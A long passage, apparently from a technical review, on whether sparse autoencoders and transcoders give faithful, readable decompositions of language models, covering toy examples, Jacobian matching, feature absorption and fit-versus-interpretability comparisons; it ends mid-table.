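The percentages are low partly because most of the features were rare. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences. An SAE that finds those features has learned a useful part of the data, but it has missed the rare features, and its explained variance doesn't show this. The version with equally common features is stronger evidence because rarity can't explain its low recovery rate.

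The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real text. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered features best, while the other designs explained much of the variance but recovered features poorly. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions remained competitive with the trained one. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone could understand the latents. It supports only the claim that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. The original argument for SAEs assumed that it did, which was one of the argument's weak steps.

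### What a high score is evidence for

In Heap and colleagues' appendix, fuzzing scores are above 0.8 for 10 of the 16 latents from the trained model, 37 of the 48 from the random models, and none of the 16 from the control. A score above 0.8 is therefore good evidence that a latent responds to something consistent in the text, but almost no evidence that the network learned it, since latents from the random models score that high at least as often as those from the trained model.

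The evidence about faithfulness is less direct. The random-network study changed what the network had learned and did not test whether the latents were unfaithful. The soft-frozen SAEs are a closer test, because their directions had to stay near random starting points and they explained less variance, yet their interpretability fell by only 0.03. This result and the earlier examples of readable units that misdescribe a network make a high interpretability score weak evidence of faithfulness. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs but do not reject SAEs themselves. They did not test transcoders and don't claim that transcoders would show the same gaps.

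Other scores can distinguish trained SAEs from random baselines. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for the image model CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activations. One existing measure, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Only the paper's own scores for matching latents to annotated concepts, and another called TAPAScore, clearly separated the trained SAEs from both alternatives. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training frozen baselines alongside any new SAE design, with several runs where possible, and considering the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each test. Heap and colleagues likewise recommend routine comparisons with random models.

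A test that gives high scores to random networks may give equally high scores to faithful descriptions of trained ones. For example, the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied is easy to recognise, and the model uses what it represents. The lower scores in the deeper layers of Pythia suggest that abstract latents are harder for a language model to explain, but an abstract latent is not necessarily a more faithful one. To find out whether faithfulness itself lowers the scores, researchers have to compare more and less faithful decompositions of the same network.

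## How sparsity training produces readable units that misdescribe the network

A transcoder's training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,[S(z)]$$

The first part of the loss is the squared error of the predicted output *ŷ*. The second part, *S*, grows with the number or strength of the active latents *z*, and *λ* sets its weight. Neither part depends on how the network arrives at its output. If the network uses three mechanisms where one latent would give the same answer on the training data, the single latent has a lower loss than a separate latent for each mechanism. The single latent may also be easier to label, since a latent that is active in one narrow situation has a short description. Researchers have observed this in small networks with known mechanisms and have found less direct signs of it in language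 models.

### A latent for one repeated data point

Olah's absolute-value network, the source of the readable but unfaithful latent described earlier, needs only two ReLU neurons for each input number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

If *xᵢ* is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. In the basic training data, each *xᵢ* is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the network's own neurons.

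With copies of the point *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) in the data, the transcoder learned the unfaithful latent, which Olah calls a datapoint feature. It contributes

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where *w* and *b* are learned numbers. Suppose *w* is 1 and *b* is 2. The latent then adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and is active only if the result is positive. On *p* the result is 1, so the latent outputs *p*, which is correct. The transcoder's latents for the three separate numbers shifted so that they were no longer active on *p*.

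The transcoder and the network respond differently to a small change in the input. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the network's first three outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1. The latent's strength also falls to 0.9, so if no other latent is active, the transcoder's outputs are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The transcoder's second and third outputs depend on the first input, which never happens in the network.

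A transcoder learns a latent like this only if its training data contains a repeated point and its loss rewards sparsity. When Olah varied how often the point was repeated and how strongly the loss rewarded sparsity, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two. In one run, repeating the point in 5% of the data was enough to cause memorisation. A datapoint feature can still be faithful if the language model itself memorised the passage, as language models very likely do with some of their training text.

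### Comparing responses as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at *p*, and with *w* = 1, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Jacobian matching adds the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices to the training loss. Here the sum is 6. Computing whole Jacobians would be extremely expensive in a large layer, so Olah estimates the sum from the two models' responses to a small push in a random direction *v*:

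$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\rVert^2$$

With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared from the toy transcoder, but the latents for the three numbers still differed slightly from the network's neurons.

A transcoder trained to match the network's Jacobian can improve the match artificially by using latents with large weights and a very negative threshold term. These latents are barely active, so they add little to a penalty on activation strength, but they change the Jacobian a lot. A sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active latents reduces the advantage of using them. A perfect match may not even be desirable if the network uses superposition. When a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that feature and nine small ones for the others. A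 good description would leave out the small components. Olah presents these ideas as preliminary and has low confidence in them.

In language models, transcoders match the Jacobian poorly. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025) that the match in an 18-layer model seemed to get worse as transcoders got larger. The match is poor partly because a transcoder with 50 active latents has a Jacobian of rank 50 at most, so it can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions. The researchers got a better match by replacing the latents with sparsely active linear maps, which don't limit the rank as tightly.

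In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B. Almost all of this similarity came from latents that nearly copied a single neuron of the network. The other latents alone reached only about 0.05, and most of them failed to reappear when training started from different random weights. Of roughly 256,000 latents in one transcoder, about 20,400 had a close match in a second run, and 12,600 of those were near-copies of neurons.

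Some of the latents that match no neuron are very readable. Many respond to a particular two-word phrase, which individual neurons in the same kind of model almost never do. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model itself represents such features. Their Jacobian test can't resolve this because it covers only tiny changes to the input.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives some evidence in the transcoders' favour by comparing them with SAEs on a model whose true output directions are known. The transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, against 0.465 for the SAE's. Having to reproduce the layer's behaviour apparently rules out some of the convenient but wrong directions that an SAE can use. But the transcoder's directions still fell well short of matching the true ones, even though its predictions were nearly perfect, with a normalised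 error of only 0.01.

### Unfaithful or merely complicated

Olah sorts the common complaints about SAEs and transcoders into two kinds. In a failure of faithfulness, the units capture the wrong mechanism, as the datapoint feature does. In a failure of simplicity, they capture the right mechanism in a needlessly complicated way, for instance by approximating one multidimensional feature with many separate latents. Olah is more worried about faithfulness, because needlessly complicated units make the network harder to understand but still describe it correctly.

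Lindsey and colleagues describe transcoder latents that each handle one kind of sum, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Each latent has a clear label that is in some sense accurate. But other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them by transforming that arrangement. A separate latent for each of the 100 pairs of final digits hides this shared method, and may lead readers to think the model looks up answers that it actually computes.

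### A two-step calculation turned into one step

Olah points out that a per-layer transcoder can differ from the network only to a limited extent, because it has to predict the network's real activations after every layer, with a single nonlinear step in between. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, since a latent in an early layer can write directly to the output of a later one. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a small network to test whether a transcoder with this freedom would skip steps in the network's computation.

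The network computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, which reads those four:

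$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = −1 and *d* = 1, then *e* and *h* are both ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, while *f* and *g* are both ReLU(−3) = 0. The second layer gives *i* = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the expression is true. Changing *c* to 1 reduces both *h* and *i* to 0.

Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the network perfectly. The per-layer transcoder's second-layer latents take *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* as inputs, as the network's own neuron does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder used eight of its 32 first-layer latents and none of its second-layer ones.

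It could do this because a single latent can recognise a whole input. For the input worked out above, a suitable latent would be

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$$

which is 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. Such a latent can write the correct *e* and *h* to the first layer's output and the correct *i* to the second layer's. Four of the trained latents play this role, one for each input that makes the whole expression true. On those four inputs, one latent is active and sets every value. The other four latents detect cases in which one of the XORs is false. On the 12 inputs that make the expression false, two or three latents are active, and their contributions cancel wherever the result should be off.

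Each of the eight units has a simple label, such as "*a* and *d* are true, *b* and *c* are false". But a diagram drawn from them shows the inputs determining *i* directly, when in the network *i* depends on the inputs only through *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*. When Lange and colleagues cut the connection between the two layers, the network could no longer compute the expression, even though that connection does nothing in the transcoder's version.

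### Why extra decoders are nearly free

The transcoder's shortcut needs latents that write to both layers. Each set of directions that a latent writes to one layer is called a decoder. Some transcoders allow a fixed number of active latents and charge nothing for decoders, so an active latent can write to any number of later layers at no cost. Others penalise the length of a latent's decoders, but they first join them into one long vector. For *N* decoders of length 1, the joined vector has length

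$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

A latent that writes to nine layers therefore costs 3, while nine latents that write to one layer each cost 9.

Lange and colleagues suggested adding up the lengths separately, which would remove the reduction in the penalty. Jakob Hansen reports trying this a little on cross-layer transcoders for the Qwen 3 models, without much effect on how unevenly the active latents were spread across layers. An informal trial can't rule the explanation out, but it suggests that the square root is not the whole cause. Even under the full penalty, using an already active latent to reduce the error in a later layer might still add less to the penalty than using a new latent there.

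Replacing a chain of similar latents with a single latent can still be faithful if several layers build up the same feature together. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Ameisen and colleagues in which cross-layer transcoders cut the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Shorter paths are easier to read, but path length alone doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from merging repeated work and how much from skipping steps the network actually takes.

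### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Lange and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, training both kinds of transcoder in nearly the same way. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoder had about the same number in every layer. The sparsity-penalty argument predicts this difference, but the evidence is indirect, since an early latent that writes to many layers may be describing a feature that actually persists.

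Researchers traced which layers of Gemma 2 2B contributed to its top prediction on several dozen prompts. With a per-layer transcoder, contributions built up steadily with depth, while with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of them came from the first two layers. The two transcoders came from different developers, so differences in training could explain some of this.

One prompt was the MIT software licence, where Gemma predicts *sell* after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer transcoder, one group of latents promoted forms of *sell* and another promoted present-tense verbs in lists. The verb latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering them in the negative direction made the model predict *selling* instead of *sell*. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer transcoder,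 whose diagram suggested that the model had memorised the licence.

The steering result is good evidence that the model uses something like the verb latents, but it doesn't prove that the per-layer account of the licence is right. Lange and colleagues allow that the model may use a shallow lookup here, and that the extra step may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoder. In two other cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found preliminary evidence that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

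### Whether it matters when the outputs agree

A commenter on the Boolean experiment argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing values other than 1 and −1. The researchers agreed that the test would be worthwhile, but they consider faithfulness a stronger claim than correct prediction. For example, two programs might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools, and no input would reveal the difference. The commenter accepted this as a definition of faithfulness but still cared only about wrong predictions.

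The toy network gives some support to each side. Four latents of the kind shown above, one for each true case, compute the right *i* for every input between −1 and 1, including fractions that never appeared in training. They fail only outside that range. On the input (2, −1, 0, 0), the network has *e* = 2 and *i* = 1, while all four latents give 0. (The trained latents overlap more than these idealised ones and might fail sooner.)

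But researchers also want to predict the effects of changing the network. In the earlier example, setting *e* to 0 before the second layer runs changes *i* from 1 to 0. Someone relying on the four latents would expect no change, because in that description *i* does not depend on *e*. An unfaithful description can therefore be right about every ordinary input and still wrongly predict the effect of an edit.

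### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes the simplest case. A parent latent has direction *d* and strength *z*. Its children share that direction and divide the parent's inputs among them, so that each child is active only on its own set *A<sub>k</sub>*:

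$$\sum_k \big(z\,\mathbf{1}_{A_k}\big)\, d = z\,d$$

Exactly one child latent is active whenever the broad parent latent would have been. The reconstruction and the number of active latents stay the same, so splitting the parent doesn't change the training loss. If the children's directions can also adjust to fit their own inputs, the reconstruction improves and splitting lowers the loss.

The loss can strongly favor larger dictionaries. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers with data drawn from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best possible dictionary of two latents, over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

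Narrower latents are often easier to label. Cunningham and colleagues interpreted several latents for apostrophes in different contexts as a finer set of meanings. The network may make those distinctions too, or they may exist only because the dictionary was large enough to include them. Splitting a latent into narrower ones doesn't always make the units more readable. In GPT-2 small, at least ten latents together represented a single two-way distinction about word position, and each was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning.

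In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general one's job. Suppose one latent stands for words that begin with S and another for the word *short*. On *short*, both should be active. But the dictionary can instead add the S direction to the *short* latent and leave the general latent off:

$$1 \cdot w_{\text{S}} + 1 \cdot w_{\text{short}} = 1 \cdot (w_{\text{S}} + w_{\text{short}})$$

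The reconstruction is identical, but the sum of the strengths falls from 2 to 1. If the two directions are perpendicular and the penalty accounts for their length, it falls from 2 to √2, by the same arithmetic that lets extra decoders add little to the penalty.

This happened in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent tracked words beginning with S quite well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with a separately trained classifier. But it did not activate on *short*; a latent specific to that word activated instead. Removing the specific latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other latent had little effect. The label "words beginning with S" fits the general latent's strongest examples, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from its inactivity on *short* that the model had not detected an S. Across many SAEs, average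 absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Shi and colleagues caution that these rates come from a single spelling task and depend on thresholds the experimenters chose by hand.

Dictionaries that are too small instead merge features that tend to occur together. Shi and colleagues note that merging is an error only if the network keeps the features apart. Similarly, splitting a feature into several narrow latents would be faithful if the network had a separate mechanism for each.

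### Whether units multiply with capacity

If a decomposition finds mechanisms that exist in the network, it should eventually stop finding new units as its capacity increases. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on their small language model. They repeated the parameter decomposition with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and counted those that were active at least once over a million tokens. The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, and neither the sparsity nor the reconstruction changed much. They also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. Nearly all the latents were in use at both sizes, so the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size.

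They attribute this to the requirement that unneeded subcomponents be removable in any combination, which also guards against the lookup table described earlier. Suppose the decomposition split a mechanism that needs two subcomponents into 50 specialised ones, each suited to different inputs, and marked one as necessary at a time. Testing different combinations of removals would leave some of the other 49 switched on. Their outputs would add to the correct one, making the total too large and pointing it in the wrong direction. Transcoders aren't tested this way because their inactive latents contribute nothing. However, the protection depends on how well the decomposition meets the requirement, and long adversarial searches still broke this one.

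More latents could also mean that the larger transcoders captured real features that the smaller ones missed. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that units write to, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of the latents had more than one match in the larger one, as expected if latents were splitting. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest.

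The 2.7% figure is weaker evidence against splitting than the flat count of live subcomponents. Because the largest decomposition had no more live subcomponents than the smallest, there were fewer candidates for a second match, and subcomponents also match less closely across runs than transcoder features do. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed only the random starting point, the average similarity between a subcomponent's output direction and its closest match in the other run was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Even the flat count doesn't establish that the 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents are the network's own mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case different runs could produce different subcomponents without any of the runs being wrong.

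## Does a closer fit to the network's output cost interpretability?

Sparsity training can make a decomposition readable but wrong, though that doesn't mean a more accurate decomposition must be harder to read. Testing this requires scoring several decompositions of the same network for both faithfulness and interpretability. Researchers have done this with SAEs and transcoders. Most of these comparisons use a language model to score interpretability and measure faithfulness by the rise in prediction loss, which shows how closely a decomposition matches the network's outputs, not its mechanisms.

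### How sparsity creates or hides a trade-off

Raising L0 usually improves the fit, because the decomposition can combine more directions at each token. It also makes each latent active more often. The average share of tokens on which a latent is active is

$$\frac{L_0}{\text{number of latents}}$$

With 32,768 latents, the average latent is active on about 0.1% of tokens at an L0 of 32 and about 0.2% at an L0 of 64. A latent that is active on less text can have a narrower meaning, which is easier to describe. Two methods with different L0s can therefore get different interpretability scores even if neither has better units.

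The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the increase in prediction loss, followed by the average detection score.

| Method | L0 = 25 | L0 = 50 | L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.30, 0.84 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.12, 0.74 |
| New A | 0.20, 0.84 | 0.12, 0.80 | 0.07, 0.74 |
| New B | 0.15, 0.80 | 0.09, 0.76 | 0.05, 0.70 |

At any given L0, New A fits better than the old method and is just as readable. But comparing the old method at an L0 of 50 with New A at 100 might suggest that a closer fit makes the units less readable, because the loss increase falls from 0.20 to 0.07 while the readability score falls from 0.80 to 0.74. New B's units are less readable than the old method's at every L0, but comparing New B at 25 with the old method at 50 doesn't show this, because New B fits better there and has the same score.

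Matching L0 is the right way to test whether a closer fit makes units harder to read. Matching the loss is better for finding the most readable units at a required accuracy. One pair of SAEs is poor evidence for either purpose, and Karvonen and colleagues advise training each method at several values of L0 between 20 and 200.

### Training on the network's output

An ordinary SAE learns to reproduce activations, including variation that the network ignores. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve the network's predictions instead. In end-to-end training, the SAE's reconstruction passes through the rest of the frozen network, and the loss compares the final output *ŷ* with the original output *y*:

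$$\mathcal{L} = D(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i z_i + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{k} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert^2$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the second term penalises the latents' strengths *z*. The optional last term compares the activations *a* at each of the *n* later layers with their original values. Without it, the SAE matched the output, but the activations in later layers were far from their original values, and training with a new random seed produced quite different latents. Braun and colleagues scored interpretability only for the version with the last term, so their finding of no loss of interpretability doesn't cover pure end-to-end training.

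They trained both kinds of SAE on the same data for three layers of GPT-2 small, with 46,080 latents in each SAE. GPT-4 Turbo explained about 200 latents per SAE, using the five examples that activated each latent most strongly. GPT-3.5 Turbo then simulated the latents' activity on other strongly activating examples. Each pair of numbers below lists the ordinary SAE first, and a positive difference favours the end-to-end SAE.

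| Layer | Matched on | L0 | Loss increase | Difference in score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | L0 | 18.4 / 17.9 | 0.101 / 0.039 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| 6 | L0 | 42.8 / 36.8 | 0.228 / 0.124 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) |
| 10 | L0 | 74.9 / 70.2 | 0.202 / 0.144 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) |
| 2 | Loss | 73.5 / 36.2 | 0.016 / 0.015 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| 6 | Loss | 69.4 / 36.8 | 0.144 / 0.124 | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
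| 10 | Loss | 162.7 / 70.2 | 0.122 / 0.144 | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

At a similar L0, the end-to-end SAEs fit the network's output much better than the ordinary SAEs and had about the same interpretability scores, although the intervals don't rule out scores up to 0.07 lower. At a similar loss, they scored higher in two layers. In layer 6, the same end-to-end SAE appears in both comparisons, so its apparent advantage of 0.10 comes from which ordinary SAE it is compared with. The ordinary SAE with an L0 of 69 scored about 0.11 lower than the one with an L0 of 43. But lower sparsity doesn't always reduce the score. In layer 10, the ordinary SAE's score hardly changed when its L0 more than doubled.

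End-to-end training can leave out directions that barely affect the network's output, such as one in layer 10. Replacing the activations' component along this direction with values from other texts, at every token except the first, changed the output by a divergence of only 0.01. The ordinary SAE still reproduced this component faithfully. It had 593 latents in a cluster that pointed away from the direction and had no obvious common theme, while the end-to-end SAE had two latents in that cluster. In layer 6, the end-to-end SAE had latents for *by* in a broad range of contexts, while the ordinary SAE had separate latents for phrases such as "led by" and "stop by".

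In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) found a way to get a similar fit with less compute. Training an SAE in the ordinary way and then switching to a combined output and reconstruction loss for the last 25 million tokens closed 20% to 50% of the gap in prediction loss. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained this way usually matched or beat those trained with the combined loss throughout. The latter scored notably lower on causal editing, absorption and two tests that remove a concept by ablating latents.

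These tests measure how well latents separate concepts, which is related to readability but not the same as it. The two kinds of SAE fit the output about equally well, so a closer fit can't explain the end-to-end SAEs' lower scores, though Karvonen suggests that these SAEs might be more faithful and less interpretable by current measures. The lower scores might come from how the training data is batched. End-to-end training has to process whole passages, so neighbouring tokens end up in the same batch, whereas ordinary training shuffles them. Karvonen suspected this, but a larger batch made little difference in a test on the short version of the training.

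### Skip transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared transcoders with SAEs trained on the output of the same MLP layers. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from the layer's input straight to its output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_2\, \mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_2$$

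TopK keeps the *K* strongest latents and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is the same for every method with the same *K*. Paulo and colleagues also kept the number of latents and the 8 billion training tokens the same within each comparison. Each pair or triple below lists the SAE first, then the plain transcoder if they tested one, then the skip transcoder. Each score is an average over 500 latents, with examples from the whole range of activity.

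| Model | Latents | L0 | Loss increase (%) | Detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10 / 1.23 / 0.73 | 70.2 / 78.7 / 80.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79 / 1.46 / 0.59 | 67.2 / 77.5 / 81.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49 / 0.43 | 72.7 / 83.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50 / 1.00 | 71.7 / 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60 / 0.53 | 75.8 / 79.6 |

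In every row, skip transcoders fit the layer's output more closely than the SAEs and had more readable latents. Plain transcoders also had more readable latents than the SAEs but a worse fit, which looked like a trade-off. Adding a skip connection to handle the linear part of the layer's computation removed that trade-off.

The first two rows also show the effect of doubling L0. The SAE's loss increase fell from 1.10% to 0.79%, and its detection score fell by 3 points. The skip transcoder's fit improved too, but its score stayed the same. (The plain transcoder fitted worse with more active latents, which should not happen and suggests that single training runs are noisy.)

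The Gemma result should carry less weight because the SAEs may have been poor. At four layers of that model, they explained only about 17% to 22% of the variance, compared with 67% to 82% for the skip transcoders. On Pythia-160M, the SAEs explained at least 76%. Transcoder latents also read the layer's input while these SAEs read its output, so the transcoder latents may be easier to describe partly because of which activations they read.

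### Better fit from parts that nobody scores

The skip connection can improve the fit without lowering interpretability scores partly because it isn't one of the scored units. It is a dense matrix, and Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work. Even if all of a transcoder's latents have clear labels, much of its accuracy may come from the skip connection, which has none.

Karvonen obtained about 60% of the benefit of the short output training by adding a small correction to an ordinary SAE's reconstruction, leaving the SAE itself unchanged. Detection and fuzzing scores depend only on when latents are active, which the correction doesn't affect, so this kind of improvement can't reveal a trade-off between fit and interpretability. It does show that some of an ordinary SAE's error has a simple cause unrelated to which latents it has found.

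### Richer encoders

The encoder of an ordinary SAE computes one weighted sum of the activations for each latent, then applies a simple nonlinear function. When the dictionary's directions overlap, each sum also includes contributions from other latents. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder can't recover the right strengths for every sparse input, even where a more powerful procedure could. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt then tried an encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 neurons on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, with the same number of latents (16,896), sparsity penalty and 406 million training tokens as an ordinary SAE.

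The normalised reconstruction error fell from 0.061 to 0.055, and the median interpretability score rose from about 0.6 to 0.83. That score was F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are right) with recall *R* (the share of active examples that the judge accepts):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The rise in readability is large, but there are several reasons to be cautious about it. The new encoder had a lower L0 (31.1 instead of 35.7) and more latents that were never active (22% instead of 11%). If half of the test examples were active, a judge that always answered "yes" would score 0.67, which is above the ordinary SAE's median. O'Neill and colleagues also report a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856 for the difference between three methods, each with 500 latents. The largest possible value for 1,500 observations is 1,499, so either the test included more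 observations than latents or the figure is wrong.

The difference in L0 seems too small to account for the whole gap. A third method, which finds the latents' strengths by repeated adjustment, had an effective L0 of about 19 and also scored about 0.6, although O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned it well. They did not measure how any of the methods affected GPT-2's predictions. The result also does not settle the old worry that powerful encoders may detect properties of the text that the network never uses.

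### Cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders and neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons, per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders in their 18-layer model. For neurons, they set every activation below a threshold to zero and varied the threshold. Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on reconstruction, sparsity and two interpretability scores assigned by language models, and both did much better than neurons. Interpretability and reconstruction both improved as the transcoders grew. The largest cross-layer transcoder, with 10 million latents, had an error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88.

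The two kinds of transcoder were compared at equal numbers of latents, but a cross-layer latent has more weights. With 17 layers to write to, it has nine output directions on average, compared with one for a per-layer latent. The larger dictionaries also trained for longer.

The cross-layer transcoder's advantage depends on how fit is measured. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to reconstruction errors. In one pair of diagrams for the same prompt, it was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for the per-layer one. Completeness, which gives partial credit for each unit's explained inputs, was nearly equal at 0.80 and 0.78.

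In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the original model and in a version built from the cross-layer transcoder, corrected so that the two agreed exactly beforehand. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew over further layers. Larger dictionaries had more readable latents and more accurate reconstructions, but they did slightly worse on the direction of the effects and clearly worse on their size, which prediction loss would not have revealed.

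The verdict on neurons has since become less clear. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and treated positive and negative activity as separate units. Used directly, these neurons fitted badly. After they trained one linear map to correct each layer's output, the model's predictions were closer to the original than with transcoders, though the activations still matched less well. The neurons were about as readable as transcoder latents at their strongest activity but clearly less readable over the whole range. The preferred method therefore depends on whether one tests only predictions and top examples or tests reconstruction and the full range of activity.

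### SAEBench and the size of the dictionary

In SAEBench, the widest comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and target L0s from 20 to 640. For a given design and size, raising L0 improved the fit but often reduced interpretability. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all their tests.

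Between designs, the pattern was less regular, and the ranking by fit did not reliably predict the ranking on other tests. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK had the best fit and ReLU, the original design, had the worst. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific latents together in a hierarchy, fitted slightly worse than BatchTopK and TopK but separated concepts much better. SAEBench's interpretability score can also hide differences. For each latent, the judge sees 10 random texts and 4 that activate it, so a judge that always answered "not active" would score 0.71.

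Larger dictionaries generally improved both loss recovered and interpretability. But at a fixed L0, the latents in a dictionary four times as large are active a quarter as often on average and tend to be narrower. For most designs, larger dictionaries also had worse absorption, and ablating a fixed number of their latents removed a concept less effectively. Larger dictionaries don't always fit better, either. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that for attention layers in Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs with 65,000 latents recovered the model's performance less consistently than SAEs with 16,000 at the same L0, possibly because of feature splitting.

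Splitting latents can also raise the average score by itself. In a hypothetical dictionary with one latent that scores 0.9 and another that scores 0.6, the average is 0.75. If a larger dictionary splits the first latent into four that also score 0.9 and leaves the second unchanged, the average rises to 0.84, although the second latent is no easier to understand.

An average score over latents also gives rare and common ones equal weight. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, near-copies of neurons made up 5.9% of the transcoder's latents but 57.9% of all latent activity. The average score for a random sample of latents would mostly describe the other kinds, which account for less than half of the activity.

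Two other projects deal with sparsity more directly. *MetaSAEs* (2026) held L0 at 64 and added a penalty on latents that can be decomposed into simpler ones. The average fuzzing score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, while the damage to the prediction loss grew from 2.5% to 3.1%. Sparsity can't explain this trade-off because L0 was fixed, but the trade-off is small, and only 51.6% of the paired latents scored higher. The benchmark *CE-Bench* (2025) found a negative correlation between its measure of sparsity and interpretability, and now includes a sparsity penalty in its interpretability score. This makes the score unsuitable for testing whether sparsity affects interpretability.

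### Where a trade-off appears

| Comparison | Held fixed | Fit | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
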